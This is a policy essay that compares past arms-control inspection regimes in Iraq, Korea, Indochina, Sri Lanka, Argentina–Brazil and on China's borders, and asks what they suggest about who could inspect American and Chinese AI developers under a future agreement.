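The argument started again in January 1998 over a team led by Scott Ritter, a retired major in the US Marines. Ritter had worked on inspections under the 1987 American–Soviet missile treaty before joining UNSCOM. Iraq called him an American spy, which he denied.

Iraq complained that the team had nine Americans, five Britons, one Russian and one Australian. Butler counted 44 people from 17 countries in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). The counts differ because Iraq counted Ritter and the 15 inspectors who had flown in with him, while Butler included staff already in Baghdad and other visiting inspectors. An agreement that set national quotas for inspectors would have to specify which of these groups the quotas covered.

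This time Iraq asked for a different mix of nationalities. It stopped the team's work and said the work could resume only when the five permanent members of the Security Council had equal places, which would have put as many Chinese inspectors on the team as Americans. The Council condemned Iraq's refusal to let the team work. Russia wanted the Council's statement to mention the need for more nationalities, but other members rejected this, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

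Ritter resigned that August, complaining that neither the Council nor the United States would fight for immediate, unrestricted access. By then Iraq had stopped cooperating with UNSCOM. The inspectors left for the last time in December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq.

### What American intelligence did

In January 1999 the *Boston Globe* and the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The evidence is much stronger for some of their claims than for others.

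The US government admitted to one operation, in which it listened intermittently for nearly three years to the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried the listening equipment, which anyone could buy in a shop, and the recordings went to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation and wanted it because the messages could reveal how Iraq was hiding weapons. But the people hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam, so the United States also got information about his protection that one official called "a kind of windfall".

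The second operation, if it happened, was more serious, but Washington never confirmed it. Gellman (1999) reported in March, from unnamed officials and government documents, that American spies had rigged UNSCOM's camera system. In 1996 UNSCOM had begun sending video from distant weapons sites to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, he wrote, and they hid antennas inside to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. The CIA told Butler's American deputy about the operation, but did not tell Butler or his predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus.

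Ekeus doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman insisted all American intelligence work had supported UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed. In January a senior official had flatly denied placing American agents on UN teams, but by March government spokesmen would no longer repeat that denial, which makes Gellman's account more credible.

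Other claims are weaker. The Arms Control Association noted that newspapers, citing sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, had reported that information gained through UNSCOM helped the United States choose its targets for the December bombing. Lynch (1999) wrote in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that it was unclear whether the radio operation was part of a plan to overthrow Saddam. American officials denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow him.

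If Gellman was right, Iraq had more reason to fear American technicians than it could prove in 1997. But expelling six Americans would not have removed the antennas, which were inside equipment that Iraq had agreed to. An AI agreement that relied on permanent monitoring devices would carry the same risk, even if Swiss inspectors installed them. Letting the host take the devices apart would help, but Iraq apparently took its devices apart and found nothing.

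American officials told Gellman that they had weighed the danger of discrediting international inspections and decided to go ahead, because so much was at stake and discovery seemed unlikely. Officials in Washington or Beijing could easily reason the same way about a rival's most advanced AI models.

### What Iraq was protecting

Harack and colleagues present Iraq as a severe example of the transparency-security tradeoff, citing research by political scientist Gregory Koblentz. He found that Iraq obstructed the inspectors in the late 1990s largely because Saddam wanted to shield the security services that kept him alive. UNSCOM was investigating those services because it believed they were hiding weapons, so it could not do its job without learning things that might help someone kill him.

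This explains why Iraq blocked inspectors in 1998 even though it almost certainly had no stockpiles of banned weapons to protect. American searchers found none after the 2003 invasion.

Iraq had deceived the inspectors for years. Until mid-1995 it denied having a biological weapons programme. After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August, Iraq withdrew its latest biological declaration and handed over a large collection of documents, according to a chronology by the American broadcaster PBS. In May 1997 it admitted using some equipment to make the nerve agent VX, after earlier denying that it had used the equipment for chemical weapons. That September a panel of international experts unanimously rejected its next biological declaration.

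Koblentz's explanation therefore fits the later obstruction better than the earlier lies. UNSCOM could not have told the two motives apart at the time, since a guard would have turned inspectors away from a palace whether he was protecting Saddam or documents. Iraq had also destroyed many weapons in secret and then could not prove that they were gone. An AI developer that secretly deleted a forbidden model would have the same difficulty.

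### Inspectors employed by the UN

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. China, Russia and France abstained. UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) made most inspectors UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC could use experts paid by their own governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval.

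The plan also limited contact with intelligence agencies. Governments could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC's chairman or to a single office there, but the flow had to be "one-way only". Staff could ask about what they received and say what would be useful, but they could not send intelligence back.

These rules were a good safeguard against the kind of operation that Washington had admitted. UNSCOM's leaders had approved sending recordings to foreign analysts, which would have broken UNMOVIC's rules. The rules were less effective against secret infiltration, because a spy can sign a UN contract. Governments can also still put pressure on their own nationals who are paid by the UN.

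The new system also had drawbacks. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained had to compete for jobs at UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC's board of commissioners had fewer technical experts than UNSCOM's, partly because the UN wanted a wider political and geographical balance, according to McMahon (2000). An AI inspectorate could have even more trouble hiring specialists, since AI companies would probably pay them far more than the UN could.

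UNMOVIC also had less to offer governments in return for intelligence, which UNSCOM had depended on. In 1995, for instance, Ritter learned from an Israeli report that Iraq was trying to buy missile guidance parts from a Russian company. A government that gets nothing back may share less, although one that badly wants cheating exposed will probably still help.

Even after the reform, Iraq did not let UNMOVIC begin work until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. UNMOVIC left in March 2003, just before the invasion. Because Iraq was under that threat, those few months are little evidence of whether a host that is free to refuse a rival's nationals would accept them as UN employees.

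### A host that cannot be forced

The United States and China would have far more freedom to refuse inspectors than Iraq did. Iraq had lost a war, was under sanctions and faced the threat of further attack, yet it kept inspectors out for weeks at a time. Nobody could impose similar terms on China or the United States, which can both veto Security Council resolutions. When Gellman asked whether the spying would damage other arms control, a State Department spokesman called Iraq a unique case, because countries join other arrangements voluntarily.

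The United States and China would be free to leave an AI agreement, so espionage might do more damage to it than it did to UNSCOM. If Beijing found a hidden antenna in a monitoring device in Hangzhou, it could end inspections throughout China and would have a good public reason. It could use the same reason to hide a violation, as Iraq could when it complained about American inspectors.

Reciprocal inspections would give both sides some protection that Iraq and the UN lacked. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so it lost no access by expelling the Americans. If China expelled American inspectors from its data centres, it would expect its own inspectors to lose access to American data centres.

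An AI agreement could also give hosts a lawful way to object to individual inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Iraq had no such option, so its complaints about nationality quickly turned into a confrontation with the Security Council. The chemical weapons rule works because the OPCW can send someone from another country instead. If the only inspectors were Americans in China and Chinese citizens in the United States, a host could reject inspectors until none were left.

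## Inspectors from third countries in Korea, Indochina and Sri Lanka

If the United States and China refused each other's citizens as inspectors, they could ask other countries to do the work. They tried this in Korea, where American and Chinese commanders signed an armistice in 1953 that left inspections to "neutral nations". The inspections ended within three years. The outside countries for later missions in Indochina and Sri Lanka were chosen differently, and those missions failed for partly different reasons.

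### Who counted as neutral in Korea

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the fighting between the American-led United Nations Command and the armies of North Korea and China. Its text, in USC US-China Institute's *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), barred both sides from strengthening their forces in Korea. They could replace soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month, and could replace worn-out weapons with others of the same type. Replacements could enter only through ten named "ports of entry", five in each half of the country, some of which were inland railway towns.

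A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to watch these ports. The commanders defined neutral nations as "those nations whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea", so a country could be neutral even if it was close to one side. The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet satellites.

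Each of the four countries appointed one senior officer to the commission, and no fifth member could break a tie. Its 20 inspection teams each had at least four officers, drawn equally from the two sides' nominees. Ten teams lived at the ports, and the other ten were available to investigate reported violations elsewhere. The inspectors could examine weapons closely enough to check for reinforcements but had no right to study secret designs, which was an early form of managed access.

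The armistice also created joint teams of officers from the two warring sides, but these worked only in the demilitarised zone between the armies and in a nearby estuary. James Lee, a former adviser to the United Nations Command, wrote that North Korea and China had proposed the neutral commission as a substitute for wider inspections by the two sides themselves (cited in Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). If Lee is right, China wanted neutral inspectors so that enemy officers would not inspect territory that it and North Korea controlled.

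### Inspections at the ports

The inspectors saw very little in the North. They had to give two hours' notice, could check only the transports that North Korean officials had announced, and never saw original documents. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the official figures exactly. In November 1953 Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, joined an inspection of the railway station at Sinuiju, where a group of about 30 people, including interpreters and liaison officers, found many boxes of apples.

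The United Nations Command reported far more traffic than North Korea and China did. By the end of February 1954 it had declared 2,434 combat aircraft arriving and 2,838 leaving, while they had declared none in either direction, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard. But from April 1954 the inspectors faced similar restrictions in the South, where they had to apply in advance to check troop movements and no longer saw original documents.

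Real led the Swiss delegation in 1956. In the report he wrote afterwards, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023), he thought the restrictions on inspectors in the South were by then hardly compatible with the armistice. The United Nations Command sometimes offered inspectors a view from a helicopter instead of a check on the ground. It restricted inspectors mainly to prevent clashes with South Koreans, many of whom saw the Polish and Czechoslovak officers as enemy agents. In August 1955 demonstrators tried to storm an inspectors' compound at Incheon, and American troops drove them back with tear gas.

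The South Koreans' suspicion was reasonable. The Polish and Czechoslovak officers had diplomatic privileges and came from countries allied with the Soviet Union, which had armed North Korea. Lee accused them of gathering intelligence in the South. Jonsson offers no independent proof that they did, but the rules gave them an excellent opportunity to do it.

### Split votes and the end of the inspections

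The commission could not act when its members split two against two. Between November 1953 and January 1954, the United Nations Command asked it four times to investigate claims that the North was holding South Korean prisoners in its army. The Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked every request.

Even when a team went out, its members might disagree about what they had seen. In October 1953 the United Nations Command asked for a search of Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had brought in fighter planes in crates. After a delay, the inspectors found many new combat aircraft but no crates. North Korean officers would not show them the log books, which might have revealed when the planes arrived. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the planes had been there during the war, but the Swedes and Swiss refused, so the commission sent no report.

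Sweden and Switzerland came to think the port inspections were useless. In August 1955 the United Nations Command agreed to cut the port teams from five to three in each half of Korea, according to *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956). The memorandum also records that Sweden and Switzerland had decided not to leave the commission unless both sides agreed, although the United States wanted them to leave.

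On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command announced that it was suspending the commission's work in South Korea, blaming North Korean violations and the conduct of the Polish and Czechoslovak members. North Korea and China were willing to withdraw the teams temporarily if the commission could still send inspectors to the ports on request, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*. The Command rejected this. On the evening of 8 June it told the commission to remove its teams from the southern ports the next day, and within days the commission had also withdrawn its teams from the North.

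The United Nations Command had good grounds for complaint, but it also stood to gain from stopping the inspections. Its side had been more open, and by 1956 the inspections were restraining the South more than the North. Real noted that most of the Command's accusations against the Polish and Czechoslovak members concerned events before the autumn of 1955. In June 1957 the Command also renounced the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 the United States deployed nuclear weapons in South Korea.

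The commission still exists, although North Korea expelled the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995, after both countries had abandoned communism. In 2023, five Swiss and five Swedish officers were living at Panmunjom, on the southern side of the line, according to the Swiss Armed Forces (2023). Polish representatives still attend some meetings. The Swiss and Swedish officers observe military exercises and the United Nations Command's investigations of suspected violations. Gerber (2026) reports in *SKV-Newsletter Nr. III/2026* that they carry out their main tasks only in the South.

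Better voting rules would not have kept the port inspections from failing. Even an all-Swiss team would have seen only the trains that North Korea announced. Grafström thought effective control would require at least a hundred or so inspection sites instead of five on each side. But the voting rules did make cheating easier, because a government that obstructed the inspectors could rely on its friends to stop the commission from reporting it.

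### Indochina and Vietnam

At the meeting on 4 May 1956, a Canadian diplomat worried that ending the Korean inspections might weaken support for a similar commission in Indochina. The Geneva agreements of July 1954 had ended France's war there and created commissions for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, each with members from India, Canada and Poland. China helped negotiate the agreements. The United States attended the conference but did not join its final declaration.

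This arrangement differed from the one in Korea because it included India, which belonged to neither camp and held the chair. Canada was an American ally and Poland a Soviet one. In Vietnam, the commission could adopt most recommendations by majority vote, so Poland could not block them alone. But the members had to be unanimous about the violations most likely to restart the war, such as one side's troops entering the other's zone. If they could not agree, they could send majority and minority reports to the governments that had attended the Geneva conference.

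The commission had fixed teams at 14 places in Vietnam, seven in each half, and mobile teams for border and coastal areas. In its first year, it helped supervise the separation of the two armies while hundreds of thousands of civilians moved between North and South. It was most useful then because both armies wanted the separation to succeed. Later, both Vietnamese governments restricted its inspectors.

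India's vote allowed the commission to criticise both sides. In 1962 India and Canada reported that North Vietnam was sending men and weapons into the South, and that South Vietnam was accepting American military help in breach of the agreement. Poland dissented. In 1965 India and Poland joined in a report on the American bombing of North Vietnam, and Canada added its own statement about the North's conduct. The Korean commission, with two members from each camp, could not have made either finding without one camp voting against its allies. But the Indochina commission could only make recommendations, and neither report slowed the war.

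In January 1973 the United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the southern communists signed the Paris agreement on ending the war. They chose Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland to form the next commission, which would supervise the ceasefire with up to 1,160 staff. China did not sign the agreement, but in March it joined the United States and ten other parties in endorsing it. The commission's decisions had to be unanimous, whereas the previous commission had used majority voting. Members who disagreed could pass on their separate views, but these did not count as reports of the commission.

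The result was much like that in Korea. The Hungarian and Polish members resisted investigations that might embarrass North Vietnam, and the Canadians publicly complained about it. In April a missile brought down one of the commission's helicopters, killing all nine people on board. Canada announced in May that it would leave and did so at the end of July. Iran replaced it, but the commission achieved little before North Vietnam won the war in April 1975.

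Canada's departure shows another weakness of relying on third countries. They have less at stake than the rivals and can decide that the work is not worth the effort. In December 1954, Sweden's ambassador had told a UN committee that an indefinite mission in Korea was a heavy burden for a small country.

### The Tamil Tigers and the European Union

In February 2002, Sri Lanka's government and the Tamil Tigers, a rebel group fighting for a separate state, signed a ceasefire that Norway had helped arrange. Both sides agreed that Nordic monitors would watch it. Norway appointed the head of the mission, who had the final say on how to interpret the ceasefire, so the monitors could reach conclusions without a vote between two camps.

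The monitors in Sri Lanka could not punish anyone, but they could visit both sides' territory and rule on complaints. They recorded thousands of violations, most of them by the Tamil Tigers, who still accepted the mission for more than four years.

In May 2006 the European Union put the Tigers on its list of terrorist organisations. The Tigers responded by demanding that monitors from EU states leave by 1 September. Three of the five countries in the mission, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, belonged to the EU, and they supplied about 37 of its 57 monitors. Norway and Iceland sent some extra people, but the mission was left with about 30.

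The monitors from Denmark, Finland and Sweden were disqualified because their governments had joined a decision against one of the parties, even though the monitors had not changed how they worked. Their removal did not cause the return to war, since the ceasefire was already collapsing, but it weakened the mission as fighting increased. The Sri Lankan government formally ended the ceasefire in January 2008, and the remaining monitors left.

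### Friends of each side, or outsiders both accept

The missions used two ways of choosing inspectors. In Korea, each side picked countries it trusted. In Sri Lanka, both sides accepted the same countries. The 1954 Indochina commission used both methods, with one member friendly to each camp and a neutral member, India.

Each rival would find an inspection report easier to believe if it could choose inspectors from friendly countries. Washington would probably trust a Japanese inspector's report on a Chinese data centre, and Beijing might trust a Russian's report on an American one. But the host would be almost as worried about these inspectors as about the rival's own citizens. For example, an American AI company that refused to show its training code to a Chinese official would be very unlikely to show it to a Russian one.

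Inspectors whom both governments accepted would worry the hosts less and be less likely to split into two camps, though they could still disagree. But one government could later stop accepting them, as the Tigers did, perhaps because of a decision unrelated to the inspections.

An AI agreement could avoid the Korean deadlock even if each rival chose inspectors from friendly countries. Each government could have the right to order a set number of inspections without a vote, and every inspector could report separately to both governments. In Korea, individual members of a team could submit their own reports, but the armistice treated these as "information only". If each government wanted to know whether the other was cheating, neither would have much reason to insist on a joint report, because each could read the inspectors' separate reports and judge them for itself.

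Separate reports would not help if the host kept the inspectors away from the evidence, as North Korea did.

### Countries that could supply AI inspectors

Almost any country could train technicians to count chips. Reading usage logs would require experience running large clusters, which fewer countries have. Experts in training frontier models are even scarcer outside the United States and China.

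Britain is an obvious source of expertise because its AI Security Institute already tests advanced models for the government. Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Israel also have strong AI researchers. But China would be unlikely to regard any of these countries as neutral, because Israel depends on American military aid and the others are treaty allies of the United States.

Singapore looked like a better source of inspectors before it moved closer to Washington on AI. It has close ties with both the United States and China, and in 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The United Arab Emirates, which has money, large data centres and its own AI university, has also moved closer to Washington on AI, as has Qatar, which has less expertise but often mediates between enemies.

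### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed a declaration on protecting AI technology, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the text. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and other things needed for AI. The group's founding declaration was not binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*.

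The signatories agreed to protect software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage. They also want to protect the networks and energy supplies behind AI, including from unauthorised exposure of data. They plan working groups, including one on AI security. They reaffirmed that they should cooperate in enforcing their own rules on access to sensitive technology. The declaration does not mention China or inspections.

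VOA (2026) reported that a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, whether the declaration might affect the coming Trump–Xi meeting. Mao said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, but she did not threaten the signatories. The leaders met as planned four days after the signing.

The San Francisco declaration named nobody, so it gives weaker grounds for rejecting inspectors than the EU gave the Tigers in Sri Lanka when it named them as terrorists. Singapore can help protect American chips from smugglers and still report honestly on how many chips are in a Chinese data centre. Saudi Arabia had close military ties with the United States when it supervised the search of the Yinhe in 1993, yet China accepted the result.

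Still, the declaration would make Singaporean inspectors harder for Beijing to accept. They might find things at a Chinese site that their government had agreed to help Washington watch for, such as smuggled American chips. Beijing would also rely on them to expose American violations at American sites, even though the United States leads their group. Washington would have neither worry, so China would take most of the risk.

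China would find Emirati inspectors harder to accept. The United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica at the start of 2026, and in April it held the first meeting of a joint AI working group with the United States, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The two countries are also planning a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A government whose AI plans depend on American chips would have a lot to lose by accusing the United States of cheating.

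India's signature shows how far a country's position can shift. In 1954 both Cold War camps trusted India to chair the Indochina commissions, but it fought a border war with China in 1962, and soldiers from both countries died in another border clash in 2020. Sweden, one of the neutrals in Korea, has also shifted, joining NATO in 2024. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) listed Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission among those due to sign the declaration a week after the first ten. There is no known confirmation that any of them did. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reported that the EU had joined Pax Silica in June, along with Germany, the Netherlands and Greece.

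Many non-signatory countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, have good relations with both the United States and China. They could probably train enough people to count chips, but few of their engineers have worked on frontier models, so inspections of training code would be much harder to staff.

### Switzerland

Switzerland has the best claim to be an exception. It is not among the ten signatories, belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, and has a strong record in Korea. In 1956 it resisted American pressure to leave the commission because it believed it owed the same duty to both sides. When the United Nations Command gave the inspectors less than a day to leave the southern ports, the Swiss member, Real, protested formally, although the western side had nominated his country. The Swedish member kept quiet because his government had told him to.

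Switzerland also has people who could read training code. In 2025 its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model, with its code and documentation. Apertus is well behind frontier models, but its developers have trained a large model on thousands of chips and would know what to look for in another developer's records.

Beijing would have reasons to doubt Switzerland's neutrality. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company had sold rigged machines to many governments, which trusted them partly because they were Swiss. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993. In 2022 Switzerland also adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia over the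 invasion of Ukraine, and Moscow stopped treating it as neutral.

Swiss AI experts also have professional ties to the United States. Google has a large research office in Zurich, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices there. An engineer who inspected a Chinese company might later want to work for one of its American competitors. The work ban that Harack and colleagues suggest would reduce this risk but shrink an already small group of recruits.

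Using Swiss inspectors would reduce legal obstacles more in America than in China. American export rules would treat showing them controlled code as an export to Switzerland, which is much easier to license than an export to China. Chinese secrecy and data laws generally restrict all foreigners, so a Swiss inspector in Hangzhou would need much the same approvals as an American.

These objections do not rule Switzerland out. China has had a free-trade agreement with it since 2014, and both governments need only think the Swiss better than the alternatives. The more practical limit is how many inspectors Switzerland could supply. It first sent 96 people to Korea to help watch ten ports, and an AI agreement would need people with scarcer skills, perhaps for decades.

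### A mixed panel

Several countries could share the work. A panel might include Swiss, Brazilian, Singaporean and Indonesian inspectors, with the American and Chinese governments approving each person by name. Singapore's ties to Washington would matter less if its inspectors always worked beside people from countries outside Pax Silica. The panel could decide by majority vote, and any member who disagreed could write separately to both governments.

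The two governments could also agree in advance on replacements. The mission in Sri Lanka lost more than half its monitors because only Norway and Iceland were left to supply new ones. An AI inspection panel with a list of reserve countries could continue working if it lost Singapore or Switzerland. The agreement would also have to limit how many countries a government could reject at once.

A mixed panel would suit chip counts well because the work is easy to teach and the inspectors would learn few secrets. It could handle usage logs if the host removed customers' details and the panel included a few experienced engineers. The panel's diversity would be a disadvantage for inspecting training code, because a company that showed its code to inspectors from four countries would have to trust four governments not to question their inspectors about it afterwards. At least one of those governments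 might want to build a frontier model of its own.

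## Rivals inspecting each other: Argentina and Brazil, and China's borders with Russia and Central Asia

Two rivals can also do without third countries and inspect each other. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites since the early 1990s. China has exchanged inspections of border forces with Russia and three Central Asian countries since 1999. (The other main case is the American and Soviet inspections of each other's missiles, under rules such as those in FAS's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.)

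### How ABACC works

For most of the 1970s Argentina and Brazil had military governments, and each suspected the other of working towards a nuclear bomb. By 1991 both had civilian governments, and on 18 July that year they signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. The agreement set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that both countries complied. A commission with two members from each country runs the agency.

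Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian nuclear sites, and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. Most of them normally work for their own country's nuclear authorities or laboratories, and ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspection agency, calls on them for particular visits. A small permanent secretariat with staff from both countries plans the inspections and keeps the nuclear material accounts.

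ABACC had 98 inspectors in 2025, close to the 103 given in its *Annual Report 2018* (2020). They carried out 119 inspections that year, when the agency was responsible for 75 facilities and had 45 surveillance cameras in place. Ten new Argentine inspectors took the agency's general course in Buenos Aires in October 2026.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the same sites under a four-way agreement it signed with ABACC and the two governments in December 1991. The two agencies coordinate their visits, including some unannounced ones, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Other countries might suspect two friendly neighbours of overlooking each other's violations, and the IAEA's inspections help to ease that suspicion. An AI agreement between the United States and China might need a similar outside check if other governments were to rely on it.

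### The screened centrifuges at Resende

The hardest test of these arrangements came in 2004 at a new uranium enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Plants like this spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, which fuels reactors and, at much higher concentrations, bombs. Brazil said its centrifuges had a novel design that it wanted to keep from competitors. When IAEA inspectors arrived that April, Brazil let them monitor the uranium entering and leaving but barred them from viewing many of the centrifuge parts, according to the Arms Control Association.

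Brazil based its case on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspections must avoid hampering a country's technological development, according to NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants and worried about Brazil's commitment to its treaty obligations.

ABACC was easier to satisfy than the IAEA. In a statement carried by EBC's *Foreign ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004), Brazil's foreign ministry said that ABACC had already accepted the inspection procedures that Brazil was still negotiating with the IAEA. Argentina had more to fear from a Brazilian bomb than most IAEA members did, which gave its inspectors good reason to be careful, so ABACC's acceptance was not necessarily a sign of leniency.

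In October 2004 Brazil agreed to show the IAEA the centrifuges' pipes and valves while panels hid the rest. Three inspectors compared the plant with the design information Brazil had supplied before building it, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). Inspectors returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the design, the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* reported, and the two sides reached an agreement that month.

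Inspectors can account for uranium without seeing a centrifuge, because whatever enters the plant must either leave it or still be inside. If F is the weight of uranium going in, P the weight of the enriched product and W the weight of the waste, then over a long enough period:

F = P + W

The uranium-235 must balance too. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each stream:

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and turns it into fuel at 4 per cent and waste at 0.3 per cent. It should produce about 111 kg of fuel and 889 kg of waste. If the scales show only 100 kg of fuel, the inspectors have to find out whether the other 11 kg is still in the plant or somebody has taken it. They need scales and samples to do this, but no knowledge of how a centrifuge works.

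The calculation is reliable only if inspectors know every point where uranium can enter or leave. An operator with a hidden valve could draw off uranium before anyone weighed it, or feed in undeclared uranium. Rearranging the pipes between centrifuges could also help a plant enrich uranium beyond the declared level. This is why seeing the pipes and valves mattered much more to the IAEA than seeing the outside of the building.

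Some doubts remained. A little uranium always stays inside the equipment, and the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that at a plant the size of Resende the unaccounted amount could be considerable. An inspector who can't see the machines will find it harder to judge whether a loss is normal. The Wisconsin Project also suspected that Brazil was hiding where the centrifuges came from. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours of a German or Pakistani design, although a Brazilian minister called the technology entirely Brazilian. If true, the rumours would show that Brazil had obtained the design secretly, but not that it was diverting uranium, which is all the agreement was meant to detect.

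### Whether trust came first

Argentina and Brazil had become much friendlier by the time they let each other's inspectors in. They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. That November their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, declared their commitment to peaceful nuclear energy and set up a joint working group. In 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney Argentina's once-secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and the next year Sarney invited Alfonsín to a Brazilian one at Aramar. Scientists from the two nuclear programmes also visited each other.

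Neither Argentina nor Brazil had built a nuclear bomb, so neither had to give one up or reveal how it worked. Their new civilian leaders also had reason to rein in military programmes they did not fully control. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the armed forces had dug for a possible nuclear test.

A sceptic can therefore argue that trust produced the inspections. By 1991 the two governments no longer expected to fight each other, and they also wanted to reassure foreign suppliers of nuclear technology. On this view, the United States and China can learn little from ABACC because they still see each other as a threat.

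Supporters reply that the inspections have helped preserve trust when relations were poor. Javier Milei became Argentina's president in December 2023 after calling his Brazilian counterpart, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, corrupt and a communist. ABACC went on inspecting, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes many meetings with both countries' authorities. Because Argentine inspectors go to Resende, an Argentine president who dislikes Brazil's doesn't have to guess what is happening there.

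Both arguments are plausible, but they apply to different stages. Argentina and Brazil seem to have needed some trust to start inspections and less to continue them. They probably would have stayed at peace without ABACC, though we can't tell from the history. The United States and China have not yet started inspections, so the sceptic's argument matters more for them.

### What China accepted on its borders

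China's relations with the Soviet Union were once much worse than Argentina's with Brazil. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border in 1969, and both countries had nuclear weapons. In April 1990 they agreed on principles for reducing their forces there. After the Soviet Union broke up, China resumed the talks in 1992 with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, according to FAS. In Shanghai in April 1996, the five countries signed an agreement on military confidence-building, and a year later in Moscow they signed one on troop reductions.

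The 1996 agreement gave nobody a right to inspect. Its text, in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996), commits the parties to exchange figures each year on their troops and main weapons within 100 km of the border. A party holding a very large exercise there must invite the other side to send up to six observers. If one side doubts the other's conduct, it can ask for an explanation, and the other must reply within seven days, or two in an emergency. The country under suspicion may then, "at its own discretion", invite the other side to see for itself.

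The 1997 agreement introduced inspections. It treats China as one side and the four former Soviet states together as the other. Each side may keep up to 130,400 army, air force and air-defence personnel and 3,900 tanks in the border zone, with separate limits for border troops. *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*, a text on the Kazakh legal website zakonpravo.kz, gives the inspection rules. Once the reductions were complete, each side could make up to two inspections a year in the eastern part of the zone and two in the western part, for a total of up to eight a year.

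The two sides use the full inspection quota. China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026) reports that they carry out four rounds a year, eight inspections in all. The first trial inspection took place in Russia's Primorye region in October 1999, according to FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas News*.

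Each side gives the other a list of up to 100 inspectors, with their passport numbers, and can object to individuals on the other's list. The inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats. They must give at least ten days' notice, and can normally spend no more than 24 hours at one site. The host appears to have no right to refuse a routine inspection, though it can delay one in an emergency. The host can also cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors cannot enter rooms with doors less than two metres wide, too narrow for a tank. They also cannot inspect the forces in two districts around the Russian cities of Khabarovsk and Vladivostok.

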